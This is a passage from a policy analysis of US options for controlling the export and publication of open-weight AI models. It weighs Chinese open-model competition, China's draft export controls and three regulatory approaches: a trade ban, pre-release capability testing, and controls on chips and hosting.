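This argument has weakened since 2024. American companies have lost the lead in open models to Chinese ones, as Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A Chinese military laboratory now has little reason to choose an American open-weight model unless it is considerably better than Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi. Smaller countries and criminal groups depend more on open models than China does, but they can download the Chinese ones too.

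### The case against, and how well it holds up

American open-weight models have many foreign substitutes. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (August 2026). Downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue, as the article acknowledges, but they do show that a user who lost access to American weights would easily find alternatives.

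This argument is easy to overstate. Commerce lifted the June order against Anthropic after the company agreed to further safeguards, so the episode is poor evidence that foreign competition forced a retreat. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, nonetheless treats the order's end as a sign of how hard a restriction is to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. And although most models have good substitutes, the very best may not.

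The supply of substitutes could also shrink. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

The Chinese draft resembles the American rule of January 2025 in some ways. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology. That suggests some new open releases might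 need a licence, which the American rule never required.

In an October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS took China's draft export controls as a sign of "a potential shift" in the country's long-standing support for open weights. The shift may be small. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the exports banned outright under the draft would include AI agents for defence and central government work, and the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Companies were unlikely to publish those anyway. The consultation ran until 15 November, and much depends on how the ministry defines the restricted technologies in the final version.

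If China did stop its companies from publishing their best models, an American restriction would be more effective because people would have fewer alternatives. It would also do more harm to users abroad, who would have lost both of their main suppliers. Models already published, such as K3, would remain available in either case.

American influence is harder to measure. After the June order against Anthropic, Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models to the leading American ones, "at least on the margin" (quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). American executives selling AI abroad also worried that the order had undercut their pitch, according to a Politico report quoted in IAPP's *A View from DC*. That order applied to closed models. A control on publishing weights could do further damage by limiting the American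 models that foreign customers can run independently.

But much of this influence has already been lost without any restriction on publishing. Sharma, a law professor, writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that American laboratories treat open models as a side project. Sharma compares China's strategy to its earlier success with telecoms equipment, when cheap loans helped Huawei build networks that countries later found very hard to replace. With AI, the weights are free, and Chinese companies hope to sell the cloud services, chips and training that go with them.

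The comparison is less convincing for the weights themselves. Sharma accepts that a country's dependence is still shallow if its ministry can switch to an American model next quarter, and that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Countries have also been hedging, with Southeast Asia's main regional models built on both American and Chinese ones. Sharma warns that switching becomes harder as local engineers, tools and fine-tuned models build up around one supplier. If so, a short delay to one American release would do little harm, but a permanent ban could do a lot.

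Allies rely on open models, though not necessarily on the largest or on American ones. Six national model projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, were built wholly or partly on models from France's Mistral, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. An American control on very large models would not have affected those projects. A broader control might push European users towards Chinese models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting those models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

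The last objection is that export controls do not prevent domestic misuse. This is true of controls that only keep weights from particular countries, since an American criminal could still download the model. But a licence requirement for publication would also keep weights from Americans, because a developer without a licence could not post them on a public website. The requirement would therefore be more useful against crime, though Americans would bear most of the burden on research and business, under a law meant to regulate exports.

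### Three proposals compared

The three approaches below differ most in what officials would need to know before they acted.

| | Ban on AI trade with China | Capability test before release | Controls on chips and hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress, once, with agencies enforcing | The developer first, then an independent body or BIS | BIS for chips; officials and cloud companies for hosting |
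| Evidence | Where the model comes from or goes | What the model can do without its safeguards | Who the customer is, how much computing power they use, and for what |
| What it could stop | Direct dealings between the two countries | A dangerous release by a developer who obeys the rule | Some foreign training and large-scale use |
| Likeliest failure | Copies travel through other countries | The test misses a dangerous ability, or a foreign developer publishes anyway | Users run the model on their own chips or a foreign host |

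In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would ban exporting AI models to China and importing them from there. The ban would cover open-weight models, as Just Security's article on open-source controls explains. A practical advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to measure how dangerous a model is.

The ban would also treat a small translation model the same as one that could attack a power grid. On the export side, anyone in China can visit a public website, so enforcing the ban strictly would mean stopping Americans from publishing weights at all. Enforcing it loosely, for example by blocking Chinese internet addresses, would achieve little, because someone in a third country could download the file and pass it on.

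Import restrictions would affect Americans more directly. Lohn notes that even large U.S. companies use Chinese models to keep sensitive data on their own servers. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, opposes a categorical ban partly because American start-ups and scientists use open models too. Under a ban, companies would have to switch to an American open model that might be worse, or pay for hosted access and give up some privacy.

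Supporters of acting early can point to Huawei. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished. The comparison is limited, though, because model files are harder for inspectors to find than radio masts. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. Sharma, in an earlier article, doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful and notes that every restriction Congress has passed concerns the government's own purchases. For instance, the December 2025 defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

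A few months after the bill was introduced, the White House opposed controlling open weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that in August 2025, Michael Kratsios contrasted the administration's position with the talk of a ban a year earlier.

Just Security's article proposes that developers test each model before release and compare its capabilities with what is already available. Low-risk models would stay open to everyone, while a model that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers. An industry body or government agency would check the developer's work. MacCarthy wants the government to review open models as well as closed ones, but calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea".

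BIS could require a licence to publish a model's weights only if the model exceeded a stated threshold in testing. CAISI staff could first fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then test that version. The threshold would have to account for the best open models already available, or BIS would restrict American weights that added nothing new.

The test would sometimes be wrong. As CNAS's July article points out, officials have no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities, and an open model cleared under a badly set threshold spreads around the world. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models, the chance that it misses at least one of ten such models is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Users may also find better ways to use a model after its release, so a result that was correct at release could understate the danger a year later. A stricter threshold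 would catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones.

Developers' own judgements are useful but uneven. According to *Consensus Drift*, Meta concluded that one of its recent models was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. But *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published an earlier series of advanced models without releasing an assessment against its own safety framework. Under a voluntary system, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A compulsory American test would fix this for American companies, but not for Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

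The government could control only chips and hosting. BIS would decide who may buy advanced chips or rent them in large numbers, and cloud companies would check their customers and report signs of misuse. This approach builds on what BIS already does. It also leaves the decision to publish with the developer, which avoids most of the First Amendment problem and lets researchers keep working with weights on their own machines.

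The controls could slow Chinese developers but probably not stop them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restrictions on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. The low training cost of Kimi K2.5 supports this.

Requiring companies that host open-weight models to keep records and cut off attackers would burden honest customers little. In July 2026 the administration reportedly considered a much harsher measure, an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Many hosts would probably drop the models rather than risk open-ended liability, and their customers would switch to foreign hosts or buy their own chips. American officials would then know less about how people were using the models.

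The government could also penalise particular foreign companies for their conduct. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants sanctions on laboratories that use large-scale fraud to extract answers from American closed models. He would leave ordinary distillation alone, partly because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data and nobody could enforce a ban. Such sanctions would spare American users of open weights in general, and officials would need evidence that a particular company had committed fraud. The sanctions would do little to protect the public from dangerous models. Fedasiuk himself says that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress without ending it, and a company that trained a dangerous model without fraud could still publish it.
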